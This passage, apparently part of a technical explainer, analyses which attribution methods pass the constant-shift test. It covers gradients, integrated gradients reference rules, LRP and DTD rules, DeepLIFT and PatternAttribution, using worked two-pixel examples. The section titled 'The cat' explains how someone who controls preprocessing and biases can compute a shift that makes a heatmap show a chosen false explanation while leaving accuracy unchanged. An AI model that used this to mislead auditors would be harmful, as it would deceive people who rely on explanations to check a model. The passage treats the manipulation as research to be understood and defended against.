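Removing the biases does not avoid the problem. Grabska-Barwińska gradually reduced the biases of ResNet-50 to zero and fine-tuned the network to match its original outputs, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. In this version, the attributions to the input added up to 20.2, equal to the gazelle score. But shifting the images by m requires a compensating bias of −w·m in each first-layer neuron, so the network has biases again and gradient times input no longer adds up to the output.

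### Can a heatmap include the bias?

Srinivas and Fleuret's full-gradient representation reports the missing credit by listing the contribution of each bias separately from the input gradient. In the two-pixel example, the input gradient is (2, 1) for both networks, and the bias contribution is −1 for Network 1 and 2 for Network 2. Both lists are complete, but they differ, so the full representation does not pass the constant-shift test. A reader can still see that the difference lies in the bias.

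They argue that an ordinary heatmap has too few numbers for this. A linear function of D pixels has D weights and one bias, or D + 1 numbers, while a heatmap has only D. From this they derive that no saliency method can have both completeness and weak dependence for all networks that are linear within separate regions of the input space, as ReLU networks are. Completeness, which they define more loosely than usual, means that someone who has the input and its heatmap can work out the output. Weak dependence requires the heatmap to be the same everywhere within a region.

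Near the input (1, 0), Network 1 computes 2x₁ + x₂ − 1 and Network 2 computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 2. Both have the gradient (2, 1), but their outputs at (1, 0) are 1 and 4, so the input and the gradient heatmap together don't determine the output. The gradient passes the constant-shift test because it omits the constant term, the only part that differs between the two functions here.

This omission causes problems in other tests. Some researchers test saliency methods by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers and checking that the heatmap changes. Srinivas and Fleuret consider the network w₁·ReLU(w₀x + b₀) + b₁, in which b₁ does not affect the gradient. Replacing only b₁ therefore changes the network's output but not the gradient map or the guided backpropagation map.

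IG with a black reference point is complete and passes the constant-shift test when the shift is uniform. This contradicts Srinivas and Fleuret's description of input invariance as a stronger form of weak dependence, under which their theorem would imply that every complete method fails the test. The test compares Network 1 at x with Network 2 at x + m, and does not require the heatmap to stay the same as x moves within one network. Although the theorem explains why gradients pass while ignoring the bias, it does not show that a method must ignore the bias to pass.

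### The checkered box

A uniform shift changes every pixel by the same amount, so a reference point can easily be shifted with the input. Kindermans and colleagues used the checkered box as the shift to make IG with a black reference point fail. The box appeared in the heatmaps of every attribution method they tested except PatternAttribution.

For gradient times input, the shift adds an error of m ⊙ ∇f₁(x) to the scores. Scores stay the same where the pattern is zero and change elsewhere by the pattern's value times the gradient, so the outline of the pattern shows in the map. In a two-pixel example with m = (0, 1), the compensated bias is −1 − 1 = −2, and the input (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). The output is still 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, but the attribution changes from (2, 0) to (2, 1). The second pixel is black in the original picture, so its score of 1 comes entirely from the pattern.

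Every image that Network 2 receives contains the pattern, so the pattern cannot help the network tell one digit from another. A map that highlights it is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to know what separates a 3 from an 8. The map does describe part of Network 2's arithmetic. The pattern adds to the first-layer sums and the new biases subtract the same amount, but gradient times input shows only the addition.

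### The cat

The box appeared in the heatmaps as a by-product of the shift. For the cat, Kindermans and colleagues first chose the heatmap they wanted, then calculated a shift that would produce it.

Let ŝ be the desired attribution for one particular image x. Gradient times input on the shifted image gives (x + m) ⊙ ∇f₁(x). Setting this equal to ŝ and solving for the shift gives

m = ŝ / ∇f₁(x) − x

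where the division is feature by feature. In the two-pixel example, suppose that the desired attribution is ŝ = (0, 3), which gives all the credit to the black pixel. The gradient is (2, 1) and the input is (1, 0), so

m = (0/2 − 1, 3/1 − 0) = (−1, 3)

The product w·m is −2 + 3 = 1, and the compensated bias is −1 − 1 = −2. The shifted input is (0, 3). Network 2 computes 0 + 3 − 2 = 1, the same output as before, and gradient times input gives (0, 3) as intended. The target attribution does not have to add up to the output, because the bias accounts for the difference.

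Adding x to both sides of the formula gives x + m = ŝ / ∇f₁(x), so the image Network 2 receives is the desired attribution divided by the gradient. Nothing else of the original digit remains in that image, and the biases now contain the information that the digit supplied to the first layer.

To keep the digit visible, Kindermans and colleagues clipped every value of m to the range from −0.3 to 0.3. Without clipping, they write, the attribution would show only the cat. With clipping, the heatmap no longer matches the target exactly. In the two-pixel example, m becomes (−0.3, 0.3), the shifted input is (0.7, 0.3) and the new bias is −0.7. The output is 1.4 + 0.3 − 0.7 = 1, and the attribution is (1.4, 0.3), which is between the original (2, 0) and the target (0, 3) but much closer to the original.

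On MNIST, the clipped shift was still strong enough to make the cat visible with gradient times input, for which the formula was designed, and with LRP and both versions of IG. The cat did not appear with PatternAttribution.

So a person who controls the data preparation and the first-layer biases can change what a heatmap displays without changing any prediction, and checking the network's accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. This result is stronger than the one from the uniform shift because the person can choose what the false explanation shows, but it has several limitations.

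The shift is calculated for one image, but the test adds it to every image. For another image x′, the error is m ⊙ ∇f₁(x′), and the gradient may differ. Parts of the cat can then become fainter, become stronger or change sign. Even where the gradient is the same, the new image adds its own values to the map. With the unclipped shift (−1, 3), the all-white picture (1, 1) becomes (0, 4) and gets the attribution (0, 4) instead of the target (0, 3). The all-black picture leaves the neuron inactive, so its attribution is (0, 0) in both networks.

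The formula also divides by the gradient, so it is undefined when the gradient is zero, as with the all-black picture, where the gradient is (0, 0). No other formula would help, because gradient times input gives a pixel with zero gradient a score of zero whatever its value. Very small gradients require very large shifts, and once the shift is clipped to 0.3, the pixel's score can change by at most 0.3 times its gradient. The person choosing the target can therefore draw only where the network is sensitive to the image.

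The manipulation is also visible in the images going into Network 2, because a change of 0.3 is large for pixels that originally ran from 0 to 1. A cat is also an absurd explanation for a handwritten digit. Kindermans and colleagues expect a person to catch it, but they are less confident about audio and language models, where inspecting the explanation by eye is difficult or impossible. Even with images, a viewer would have little reason to doubt a map that neatly follows the strokes of the digit, and the formula works equally well for producing one. Researchers have since studied many other ways explanations can change or be manipulated, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) notes that existing work commonly judges an attribution by whether small changes to the input alter it substantially.

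## When do integrated gradients survive the shift?

Integrated gradients (IG) passes the constant-shift test when its reference point moves by the same vector as the input. This is why it passed under the uniform shift with a black image as the reference and failed with a zero vector.

### Moving the reference point with the input

Suppose that IG explains x in Network 1 with the reference point x₀, and x + m in Network 2 with the reference point x₀ + m. The formula multiplies the distance from the reference point to the input by the average gradient between them. The distance is the same in both networks:

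(x + m) − (x₀ + m) = x − x₀

The average gradient is the same too. At a fraction α of the way along the line, IG takes Network 2's gradient at

(x₀ + m) + α(x − x₀) = [x₀ + α(x − x₀)] + m

This is the matching point on Network 1's line, moved by m. The two networks have equal gradients at matching points, so the gradients agree at every step, and

IG(f₂, x + m, x₀ + m) = IG(f₁, x, x₀)

The proof works for any m, so the identity holds for the checkered box and the cat as well as for a uniform shift. It also holds when a sum replaces the integral, as long as both networks use the same values of α, because the sums then agree term by term.

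Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, reports a result that seems to contradict this. Tan repeated the test with shifts of 0.5 and moved the zero reference point along with the images. The explanation stayed the same for a uniform shift but changed for a cross-shaped one. The identity rules out such a change if Network 2 compensates exactly, so the two networks or the two reference points probably did not match. A convolutional first layer with one bias per channel would cause a mismatch, and Tan trained both convolutional and fully connected networks, but there are other possible causes.

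Tan explains the change differently, by plotting how uncertain each network is about uniform grey images of increasing brightness. The cross-shaped shift distorts this curve. But a uniform grey image in Network 2 corresponds to a grey image minus a cross in Network 1, so the two curves measure uncertainty about different pictures. Also, only the starting point of IG's path is a uniform image, so the curve does not determine the attribution.

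### What a zero reference point means in Network 2

The identity also shows what happens when the reference point stays at zero. Setting x₀ + m = 0 gives x₀ = −m, so

IG(f₂, x + m, 0) = IG(f₁, x, −m)

Using a zero baseline in Network 2 is the same as using a baseline of −m in Network 1. When m is −1 at every pixel, −m is a white image in Network 1's coding, so the original experiment compared the digit with black for Network 1's heatmap and with white for Network 2's.

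The two-pixel network f₁(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives exact numbers. Its compensated copy for m = (−1, −1) is f₂(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ + 2). The picture is again a white pixel next to a black one.

| Network | Input | Reference point | Input minus reference point | Average gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0), black | (1, 0) | (1, ½) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (0, −1) | (0, 0), white | (0, −1) | (2, 1) | (0, −1) |
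| 2 | (0, −1) | (−1, −1), black | (1, 0) | (1, ½) | (1, 0) |

On the line from black, the neuron is off for the first half and has the gradient (2, 1) for the second, so its average gradient is (1, ½) and the white pixel gets all the credit. On the line from white, the neuron is on throughout, and the black pixel gets a negative score because an all-white picture would have scored 2 instead of 1. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) restores Network 1's attribution.

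Completeness gives a quick way to detect the problem. The scores add up to f₁(x) − f₁(0) in Network 1 and, with a zero reference point, to f₁(x) − f₁(−m) in Network 2. The second total minus the first is

f₁(0) − f₁(−m)

which does not depend on x. In the example it is 0 − 2 = −2, and the totals are indeed 1 and −1. So if Network 1 gives different scores to the images 0 and −m, IG with a zero reference point fails for every input, and a user can find this out without computing a heatmap. Equal scores do not guarantee a pass, since the credit may still move between pixels.

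*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a similar failure outside MNIST. The researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel of a synthetic dataset and explained a modified convolutional network's prediction. The shift set the bodies of three frames in the image to zero, and IG gave them no credit, mostly highlighting the frames' perimeters. With a zero reference point, IG always scores zero-valued pixels zero, as gradient times input does.

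### Which rules move the reference point?

In practice a user follows a rule for choosing the reference point, such as "use zeros" or "use the average training image". Let R(X, x) be the reference point that a rule picks from the dataset X and the input x. IG with this rule passes the test for a shift m if

R(X + m, x + m) = R(X, x) + m

where X + m is the dataset with m added to every image. If the rule returns anything else, the networks compare the picture with two different references. The attributions can then agree only by coincidence, for instance if the network ignores every pixel where the references differ.

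The table applies seven rules to the two-pixel picture, using a dataset that contains each of the four black-and-white pictures once. The uniform shift is (−1, −1). The patterned shift is (0, 1), for which Network 2 computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 2) and receives the input (1, 1). Kindermans and colleagues tested the zero vector and the dataset minimum on MNIST, and the table shows their results as pass or fail. The other verdicts and all the numbers follow from the formulas.

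| Reference point | Network 1 | Network 2, uniform shift | Network 2, patterned shift | Basis of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | (1, 0) | (0, −1), fail | (⅔, ⅓), fail | tested |
| Uniform image at the dataset's minimum | (1, 0) | (1, 0), pass | (⅔, ⅓), fail | tested |
| Minimum at each pixel | (1, 0) | (1, 0), pass | (1, 0), pass | derived |
| Mean at each pixel | (1, −½) | (1, −½), pass | (1, −½), pass | derived |
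| All training images, averaged | (¾, −½) | (¾, −½), pass | (¾, −½), pass | derived |
| Blurred copy of the input | (1, −½) | (1, −½), pass | (0, 0), fail | derived |
| Noise between 0 and 1, one draw of (½, ½) | (1, −½) | (−1, −1½), fail | (⅔, ⅓), fail | derived |

The two rules based on a minimum differ only in where the minimum is taken. The dataset minimum is a single number used for every pixel. Under the patterned shift it is still 0, so the reference point stays at (0, 0) when it should move to (0, 1). In Network 1's coordinates, that reference is (0, −1), whose second pixel is darker than black, so the black pixel in the picture receives a score of ⅓. The black image reference fails on MNIST under the checkered box shift for the same reason.

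Taking the lowest value separately at each pixel avoids this, because each minimum moves by exactly the amount the shift adds at that pixel. On MNIST, every pixel is black in some training image, so both rules give the same black image for Network 1. Under a patterned shift, only the per-pixel rule gives the correctly shifted version of that image. The test therefore evaluates the rule for finding the reference point, and two rules can get different results even if they give the same image for Network 1.

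Tan defines the black reference slightly differently, as a uniform image at the lowest value in the current input. This reference also follows a uniform shift but not a patterned one.

The mean at each pixel follows any constant shift, for the same reason as the per-pixel minimum. A single mean over all pixels gives a uniform image and follows only uniform shifts. Some pipelines subtract the per-pixel mean before the image reaches the network. If the software recalculates the mean after the shift, then

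(x + m) − (mean + m) = x − mean

so m disappears and the network receives the same numbers as before. A zero reference point at the network's input then represents the mean image in both cases, and passes. Kindermans and colleagues mention this kind of normalisation as a remedy, but point out that other transformations could still defeat it. It also fails if the software keeps using a mean saved before the shift.

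*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes several references that vary from image to image or from draw to draw. One method in this 2020 article, expected gradients, averages IG over many reference points:

s = E[(x − x₀) ⊙ ∇f(x₀ + α(x − x₀))]

Here E is the average over reference points x₀ from a chosen distribution and over α from 0 to 1. *FRInGe* (2026) notes that this distribution is typically that of the data. Shifting the dataset moves every reference point by m, so the identity applies to each term and the average stays the same. In practice, the average is estimated from a random sample of terms, so an exact comparison needs the same training images and the same values of α in both runs. The shifted run must also take its reference images from the shifted dataset, because images saved under the old coding would make the method fail.

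A blurred copy replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every pixel adds the same constant to the blurred image. If the shift m is a pattern, it gets blurred too, so the reference point moves by a blurred version of m. In the example, the patterned shift turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 1). Blurring leaves a uniform image unchanged, so the input and the reference point are identical and both pixels score zero. Even a uniform shift causes errors at the edges if the blur pads the image with zeros, because the padding does not shift.

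A noise reference fails if its range stays fixed when the input shifts. Network 2 codes pixels from −1 to 0, so white is 0. If the software draws each reference pixel between 0 and 1 for both networks, every pixel in Network 2's reference is at least as bright as white. The 2020 article uses uniform noise from the valid pixel range. If the software updates that range to run from −1 to 0 and repeats the same random draws, the reference moves with a uniform shift. For a patterned shift, this works only if each pixel has its own range.

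A reference made of Gaussian noise centred on the input moves with the input for any m, if both runs use the same noise. But the article's version cuts off values outside the valid range, so this range must move too. The range must also move for the maximum-distance reference, which sets each pixel to whichever end of the range is farther from its input value.

A rule can also use the network itself to choose the reference. Tan proposes the maximum-entropy reference, the image that makes the network's class probabilities as even as possible. Since f₂(p + m) = f₁(p) for each class, if p has this property in Network 1, then p + m has it in Network 2. An unrestricted search therefore passes the test for any constant shift, as long as its starting images in the two networks differ by m and its solutions do too. Tan sometimes restricts the search to uniform images to save computation, and that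 version can pass only when the shift is uniform. Because the unrestricted search can pass under a patterned shift, Tan's claim that every reference fails under such a shift is too strong.

### Affine scale invariance

The identity is a special case of scale invariance, an axiom that predates IG and comes from the economics of cost sharing. In a cost-sharing problem, several people demand different quantities of goods, and a method divides the joint cost among them. Scale invariance requires that a change of units, such as from kilograms to tonnes, leave everyone's share the same. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, working paper 1995, journal article 1999) considers methods that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing for a demand that does not affect the cost. It shows that among these, only Aumann–Shapley pricing satisfies both scale invariance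 and a rule for pricing interchangeable goods. IG applies Aumann–Shapley pricing to models, with features in place of demands.

Scale invariance covers changes of unit but not changes of zero point. Cost sharing has little need for more, because a demand of zero means the same in kilograms and tonnes. But an attribution problem starts from one set of values and ends at another, and zero may be an arbitrary point on the scale. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, therefore use affine scale invariance, which covers both kinds of change and which they credit to a 1996 paper by Sprumont and Wang.

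Sun and Sundararajan also show why one cannot reuse cost sharing from zero to explain a change between two states. A user could divide the costs of the final and initial states separately, then subtract the initial shares from the final ones. Suppose f(x) = x₁x₂ and the input moves from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Aumann–Shapley pricing splits the final value of 2 into (1, 1) and the initial value of 1 into (½, ½). The difference is (½, ½), so the second feature gets half the credit even though it did not change. If the user first recodes both features so that the initial state is (0, 0), the same procedure gives (1, 0). The answer depends on where zero lies because the procedure goes from the initial state to the final state through zero. IG goes directly from one state to the other and gives (1, 0) under both codings.

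Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, state the axiom as follows. Let T replace one feature xᵢ with cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero. Writing A(f, x, x₀) for the attribution, the requirement is

A(f, x, x₀) = A(f∘T⁻¹, T(x), T(x₀))

The model f∘T⁻¹ converts its input back to the old scale and then applies f. Applying the rule to each feature in turn covers changes to several features.

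Their example is a model f that takes a temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. T converts the temperature to Celsius, and f∘T⁻¹ accepts Celsius, converts it to Fahrenheit and applies f. If f(x) = 0.5x, the input is 86 °F and the reference point is 50 °F, IG gives the temperature a score of 0.5 × 36 = 18. In Celsius, the model is 0.9x + 16, the input is 30 and the reference point is 10, so the score is again 0.9 × 20 = 18. The distance between the input and the reference point shrinks by a factor of 1.8, the gradient grows by the same factor, and the offset of 32 cancels in the subtraction.

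*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) also includes the axiom, but the preprint's formula converts the input in the wrong direction. For a single feature, it starts from f₁(x) = f₂((x − d)/c) but then evaluates f₂ at cx + d. If f₁ is the Fahrenheit model and f₂ is the Celsius model, then c = 1.8 and d = 32. An input of 86°F should be converted to (86 − 32)/1.8 = 30 for the Celsius model, but the formula gives 1.8 × 86 + 32 = 186.8. The reference point becomes 122, and the score is 0.9 × 64.8 = 58.32 instead of 18. The preprint's description in words is correct, as are the formulas in the 2011 and 2025 papers.

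### Why IG satisfies the axiom but can fail the test

A constant shift is a change of zero point without a change of unit. Setting c to 1 and d to each pixel's value in m gives T(x) = x + m. The converted model f₁∘T⁻¹ computes f₁(x − m), which is Network 2. For this T, affine scale invariance therefore says

A(f₁, x, x₀) = A(f₂, x + m, x₀ + m)

and for IG this is the identity proved above. IG satisfies it for every shift and every reference point, yet IG with a zero reference point fails the 2017 test.

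These results are compatible because the axiom takes the reference point x₀ as given and converts it together with the input, while the test covers the whole procedure, including the rule that chooses a reference point for each network. If that rule returns zero for both networks, the reference point has not been converted, so the axiom does not apply to the comparison.

In the temperature model, a reference point of 0 on both scales gives a score of 0.5 × 86 = 43 in Fahrenheit and 0.9 × 30 = 27 in Celsius. This error of 16 arises because 0 °C is 32 Fahrenheit degrees warmer than 0 °F, and 0.5 × 32 = 16. Using −17.8 °C, which equals 0 °F, as the Celsius reference brings the score back to 43. Tan makes a related objection that the original experiment unfairly compares a black reference, which adapts to the data, with a zero reference, which does not.

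A fixed zero reference still works when only the unit changes, because zero multiplied by any constant is zero. It therefore meets the older cost-sharing requirement of scale invariance, and fails only when the zero point moves.

### The axiom's part in characterising IG

A characterisation proves that one method is the only one with a given list of properties. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for one when they introduced IG, and Sundararajan and Najmi offered another in 2020 by reducing attribution to cost sharing. They used affine scale invariance to move any reference point to zero, where cost-sharing theorems apply. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that later work found counterexamples to the original claim and problems with both proofs, partly because results about cost functions do not directly apply to machine learning models. Their 2025 paper gives four new characterisations, two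 of which use affine scale invariance.

Path methods work like IG but may follow a curve from the reference point to the input instead of a straight line. On a monotone path, no feature moves away from its final value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among methods using a single monotone path, only IG satisfies affine scale invariance and preserves symmetry. A method preserves symmetry if it gives two features equal scores whenever swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in both the input and the reference point.

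Symmetry alone does not require every path to be straight. A method could use a straight line whenever two features have matching values at both ends, and a curved path otherwise. Affine scale invariance rules this out. If the input differs from the reference point in every feature, a change of scale can turn the reference point into a vector of zeros and the input into a vector of ones. The path must then be a stretched copy of the path from zeros to ones. All features match at both ends of that path, so symmetry requires it to be straight.

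The other characterisation compares IG with all methods that use a reference point, including those that follow no path. Besides affine scale invariance and completeness, it requires three properties:

- Linearity: the attribution for a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their attributions.
- Non-decreasing positivity: no feature gets a negative score if the output never falls along any monotone path from the reference point to the input.
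- Proportionality: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference point is zero, the scores are proportional to the feature values.

Proportionality applies only when the reference point is zero, and affine scale invariance extends its consequences to other reference points by moving them to zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models. It is reasonable to pay investors in a common fund in proportion to their investments, but a model's features need not be alike in this way.

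Affine scale invariance singles out IG only in combination with these other properties. Schut, van Liere and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Monte Carlo Multi-Feature Baseline Shapley (MMBS)*, prove that a family of methods ranging from IG to Baseline Shapley satisfies it. Baseline Shapley switches features from their reference values to their input values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. In the two-pixel example it gives the same scores as IG: (1, 0) with a black reference point in either network, and (0, −1) with a zero reference point in Network 2. The condition on the reference point therefore applies to the whole family, including methods that use no gradients.

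## Why do some relevance propagation rules fail and others pass?

Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, and Networks 1 and 2 are identical after their first-layer sums. A rule that uses only the activations, weights and biases after that point therefore assigns each neuron in the first hidden layer the same relevance in both networks. The networks differ only in their pixel values and first-layer biases. These enter in the last backward step, from the first hidden layer to the pixels, so the rule used there determines whether a method passes. A user can mix such rules in the upper layers without changing whether the method passes, and can fix a failing method by changing only the rule for the last step.

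### One formula for the last step

Montavon and colleagues derive all their DTD rules in the same way. They start at the neuron's input x and move along a straight line, in a search direction v, until the neuron's sum reaches zero. The root point is then x₀ = x − tv, and solving w·x₀ + b = 0 gives t = z/(w·v). Multiplying the weights by the distance x − x₀ splits z among the pixels. For a neuron that holds relevance r, the pixels receive

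s = r · (w ⊙ v) / (w·v)

and each pixel adds up its shares from all the first-layer neurons. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, use this general form to compare the rules. It agrees with the notation of Kindermans and colleagues whenever w·x₀ = 0, which is true of both root points that they tested.

Networks 1 and 2 have the same r and w, and the length of v cancels out, so a rule passes if v points in the same direction in both. The table applies several rules to the two-pixel example, where w = (2, 1), r = 1, and the input (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). Of these rules, Kindermans and colleagues tested only the z-rule, on MNIST. The other results follow from the formula.

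| Rule | Search direction v | Network 1 | Network 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-rule (basic LRP) | x | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | fail, tested |
| z⁺-rule | x where the weight is positive, 0 elsewhere | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | fail, derived |
| Squared-weight rule (w²) | w | (0.8, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.2) | pass, derived |
| Bounded-pixel rule (zᴮ), bounds shifted | x minus a bound | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | pass, derived |
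| Bounded-pixel rule (zᴮ), bounds left at 0 and 1 | x minus a bound | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | fail, derived |

### The z-rule

The z-rule uses the input itself as its search direction, so its denominator is w·x. The shift changes this direction from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which moves all the credit from the white pixel to the black one.

Kindermans and colleagues describe this rule as DTD with a zero root point, but that is exact only for a neuron without a bias. The root lies on the line through x and zero, and a bias moves it away from zero along that line. In Network 1 the root is (½, 0), a grey pixel next to a black one. In Network 2 it is (0, −2), which in Network 1's coding is (1, −1), a white pixel next to one that is darker than black. The rule therefore compares the picture with a different reference in each network, as IG does when its reference point is kept at zero for both.

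The scores can also become arbitrarily large. With the shift m = (−½, −0.99), the input becomes (½, −0.99), the compensated bias is 0.99 and the output is still 1. But w·x is now 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the z-rule returns (100, −99). With m = (−½, −1), the denominator is zero and the rule is undefined. The scores 100 and −99 still add up to the output of 1, so checking their sum would not reveal the problem. The variant LRP-ε adds a small stabilising number ε to the denominator, which limits the size of the scores, but they still depend on the shift.

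Versions of LRP differ in how they treat the bias. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) leaves it out of the denominator, as Kindermans and colleagues do. For the two-pixel example f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) at (1, 0), the z-rule and gradient times input both give (2, 0). After a shift of (−1, −1), the z-rule without the bias gives (0, 2), while gradient times input gives (0, −1). If the denominator is instead the neuron's full sum z, including the bias, the z-rule matches gradient times input both before and after the shift. Sarpong and Commey list the equivalence between LRP-ε and gradient times input only for ReLU networks without biases, and the constant-shift test adds a bias to compensate for the shift.

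The αβ-rule divides relevance separately among the positive and negative contributions, then multiplies the positive shares by α and the negative shares by −β, where α − β = 1. In the version that *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) analyses, a positive bias is added to the positive denominator and a negative bias to the negative one. The bias therefore receives a share of the relevance, which never reaches the pixels. With α = 1 and β = 0, the two-pixel scores are (1, 0) in Network 1 and (0, 0) in Network 2, where the new bias of 2 is the only positive contribution and receives all the relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, the scores are (2, 0) and (0, −1).

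So how a rule treats the bias changes the size of the error, but none of these versions passes. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) adds a constant neuron to represent the intercept of a support vector machine, so that the relevance calculation can include it. Doing the same for each first-layer bias would show where the missing relevance went, but the pixels' scores would still change with the shift, so the rules would still fail.

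Work on LRP since 2025 treats its dependence on zero as a known property. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) points out that LRP-ε cannot give relevance to an input of zero, calls this a sign of bias, and recommends special rules for the input layer. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) group LRP with gradient times input, as methods whose formula fixes the reference implicitly. They explain a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, three equations from the study of convection, and they subtract the mean from its inputs, so zero stands for the system's average state. If the network took the uncentred values and its first layer compensated, zero would stand for a different physical state, and the z-rule would return different scores for the same forecast.

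### The rules that DTD prescribes for pixels

Montavon and colleagues recommend different rules for pixels from the zero-root rule used in the 2017 test. They choose a rule based on the possible values of a layer's inputs. For the upper layers, whose inputs come from ReLUs and are never negative, they use the z⁺-rule, which ignores negative weights. For the first layer, they offer the squared-weight rule and the bounded-pixel rule, and they use the bounded-pixel rule for their deep networks on both MNIST and ImageNet. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) also applies the bounded rule at the pixels and the z⁺-rule above them. The failure that Kindermans and colleagues found is therefore evidence against using the z-rule at the pixel layer, as many people do under the name LRP, but not against DTD as its inventors set it up.

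The squared-weight rule is

s = r · (w ⊙ w) / (w·w)

In the example, the squared weights are 4 and 1, so the pixels get 0.8 and 0.2 of the relevance. The formula doesn't include the pixel values or the bias, so the rule passes for any constant shift without adjustment. Its root point is the one closest to x, which is (0.6, −0.2) in Network 1. The second pixel of that point is darker than black. Because root points can fall outside the pixel range in this way, Montavon and colleagues reserve the rule for inputs that can take any value.

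This rule passes because its last step ignores the pixel values. Each first-layer neuron spreads its relevance over the pixels in the same proportions for every image, so the image affects the heatmap only through the amount of relevance each neuron has. That is why the black pixel gets 0.2. In an experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues found that the rule's heatmaps were blurred and did not line up perfectly with the digits.

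The bounded-pixel rule uses the lowest and highest values that each pixel can take, l and h. Its search direction is

vᵢ = xᵢ − lᵢ if wᵢ is positive, and xᵢ − hᵢ if wᵢ is negative

This rule starts from the image that excites the neuron least, with every positively weighted pixel at its minimum and every negatively weighted pixel at its maximum. It searches for a root between that image and x, which keeps the root inside the range of real pixel values. In the example both weights are positive, so only the lower bounds matter. Network 1 has l = 0 and v = (1, 0). Network 2 has l = −1 and the same v, since (0 + 1, −1 + 1) = (1, 0). The shift adds the same amount to each pixel and its bounds, so subtracting the lower bound from the pixel cancels the shift.

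If the software keeps the old bounds of 0 and 1, the direction in Network 2 is (0, −1) and the rule gives the same wrong answer as the z-rule. Using bounds wide enough for both codings does not help, because with l = −1 and h = 1 the attribution changes from (0.8, 0.2) in Network 1 to (1, 0) in Network 2. For a patterned shift, each pixel needs its own bounds. With m = (0, 1), Network 2 receives (1, 1), and per-pixel minimums of 0 and 1 give the correct (1, 0). A single minimum of 0 for the whole dataset gives (⅔, ⅓), the same result as IG with a uniform reference image at the dataset's minimum.

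Montavon and colleagues coded their digits from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white and set the bounds to those two values. If someone reused their code and bounds on a dataset coded from 0 to 1, the code would still produce a heatmap, but with the wrong reference.

### Positive biases

DTD also requires biases to be zero or negative, to guarantee a root at the origin. Montavon and colleagues enforced this while training their networks on MNIST. The constant-shift test can break this restriction. It raises the bias of the two-pixel neuron from −1 to 2, so Network 2 is outside the class of networks covered by Montavon and colleagues' proofs, even though it does the same thing as Network 1.

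This does not matter for the bounded-pixel rule. The rule requires a root between x and the least exciting image, which exists if the neuron's sum at that image is zero or less. In Network 1 that image is (0, 0) and the sum is −1. In Network 2 it is (−1, −1) and the sum is −2 − 1 + 2 = −1. Because the sums are equal, the condition holds in both networks or in neither. A non-positive bias ensures that it holds when zero lies within the pixel range, but the sign of the bias has no meaning on its own once the zero point can move.

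Ordinary networks also have positive biases, and for ImageNet Montavon and colleagues used two existing networks unchanged. They treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that could receive relevance, which adds max(0, b) to the denominator. With this change, the bounded-pixel rule fails. Network 1's bias is negative, so its attribution is still (1, 0). In Network 2 the denominator grows from 2 to 4, so the attribution is (½, 0). The ranking of the pixels stays the same, but half of the relevance goes to a bias that exists only to cancel the shift.

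Such differences are easy to miss in code. Alber prints two implementations of the z⁺-rule in the same chapter, one that adds the bias to the denominator and one that builds a copy of the layer without a bias. This choice can decide whether the rule passes the constant-shift test, but only in the first layer, because the biases in the upper layers are the same in both networks.

### DeepLIFT

Kindermans and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT, a propagation method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, using finite differences instead of derivatives. Under Rescale, one of its two rules for ReLUs, a neuron passes back the change in its output divided by the change in its weighted input sum. Each pixel's score is its difference from the reference, multiplied by its weight and by this ratio.

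With black as the reference, Network 1's neuron has a sum of −1 and an output of 0 for the reference, and a sum of 1 and an output of 1 for the picture. The ratio is ½, and the scores are ½ · (2, 1) ⊙ (1, 0) = (1, 0). If the reference moves to (−1, −1) for Network 2, its sum is still −1, so the scores are the same. If the reference stays at zero, it represents a white picture and has an output of 2. The ratio is then (1 − 2)/(1 − 2) = 1, and the scores are (0, −1).

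An unshifted reference affects DeepLIFT more than the LRP rules because it changes the reference activations of every layer. The relevance can already differ when it reaches the first hidden layer, and no rule for the last step would correct that. If the reference moves with the data, all the activations match, and DeepLIFT passes for any constant shift. So does its other ReLU rule, RevealCancel, which uses the same differences and reference activations. *When Explanations Lie* mentions zeros and a blurred copy of the image as references. As with IG, zeros fail, and a blurred copy moves with the data only when the shift is uniform.

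### PatternAttribution

PatternAttribution uses a search direction learned from data, the pattern a, scaled so that w·a = 1. Its rule is

s = r · (w ⊙ a)

so it passes if both networks use the same pattern. Kindermans and colleagues give its root point as x₀ = x − a(w·x) and explain the pass by saying that the covariance in the pattern compensates for the shift. The root point itself does not follow the shift. The product w·x is 2 in Network 1 and −1 in Network 2, so the root moves from x − 2a to x + a for the same picture. This does no harm, because the rule divides by w·x again and keeps only the direction.

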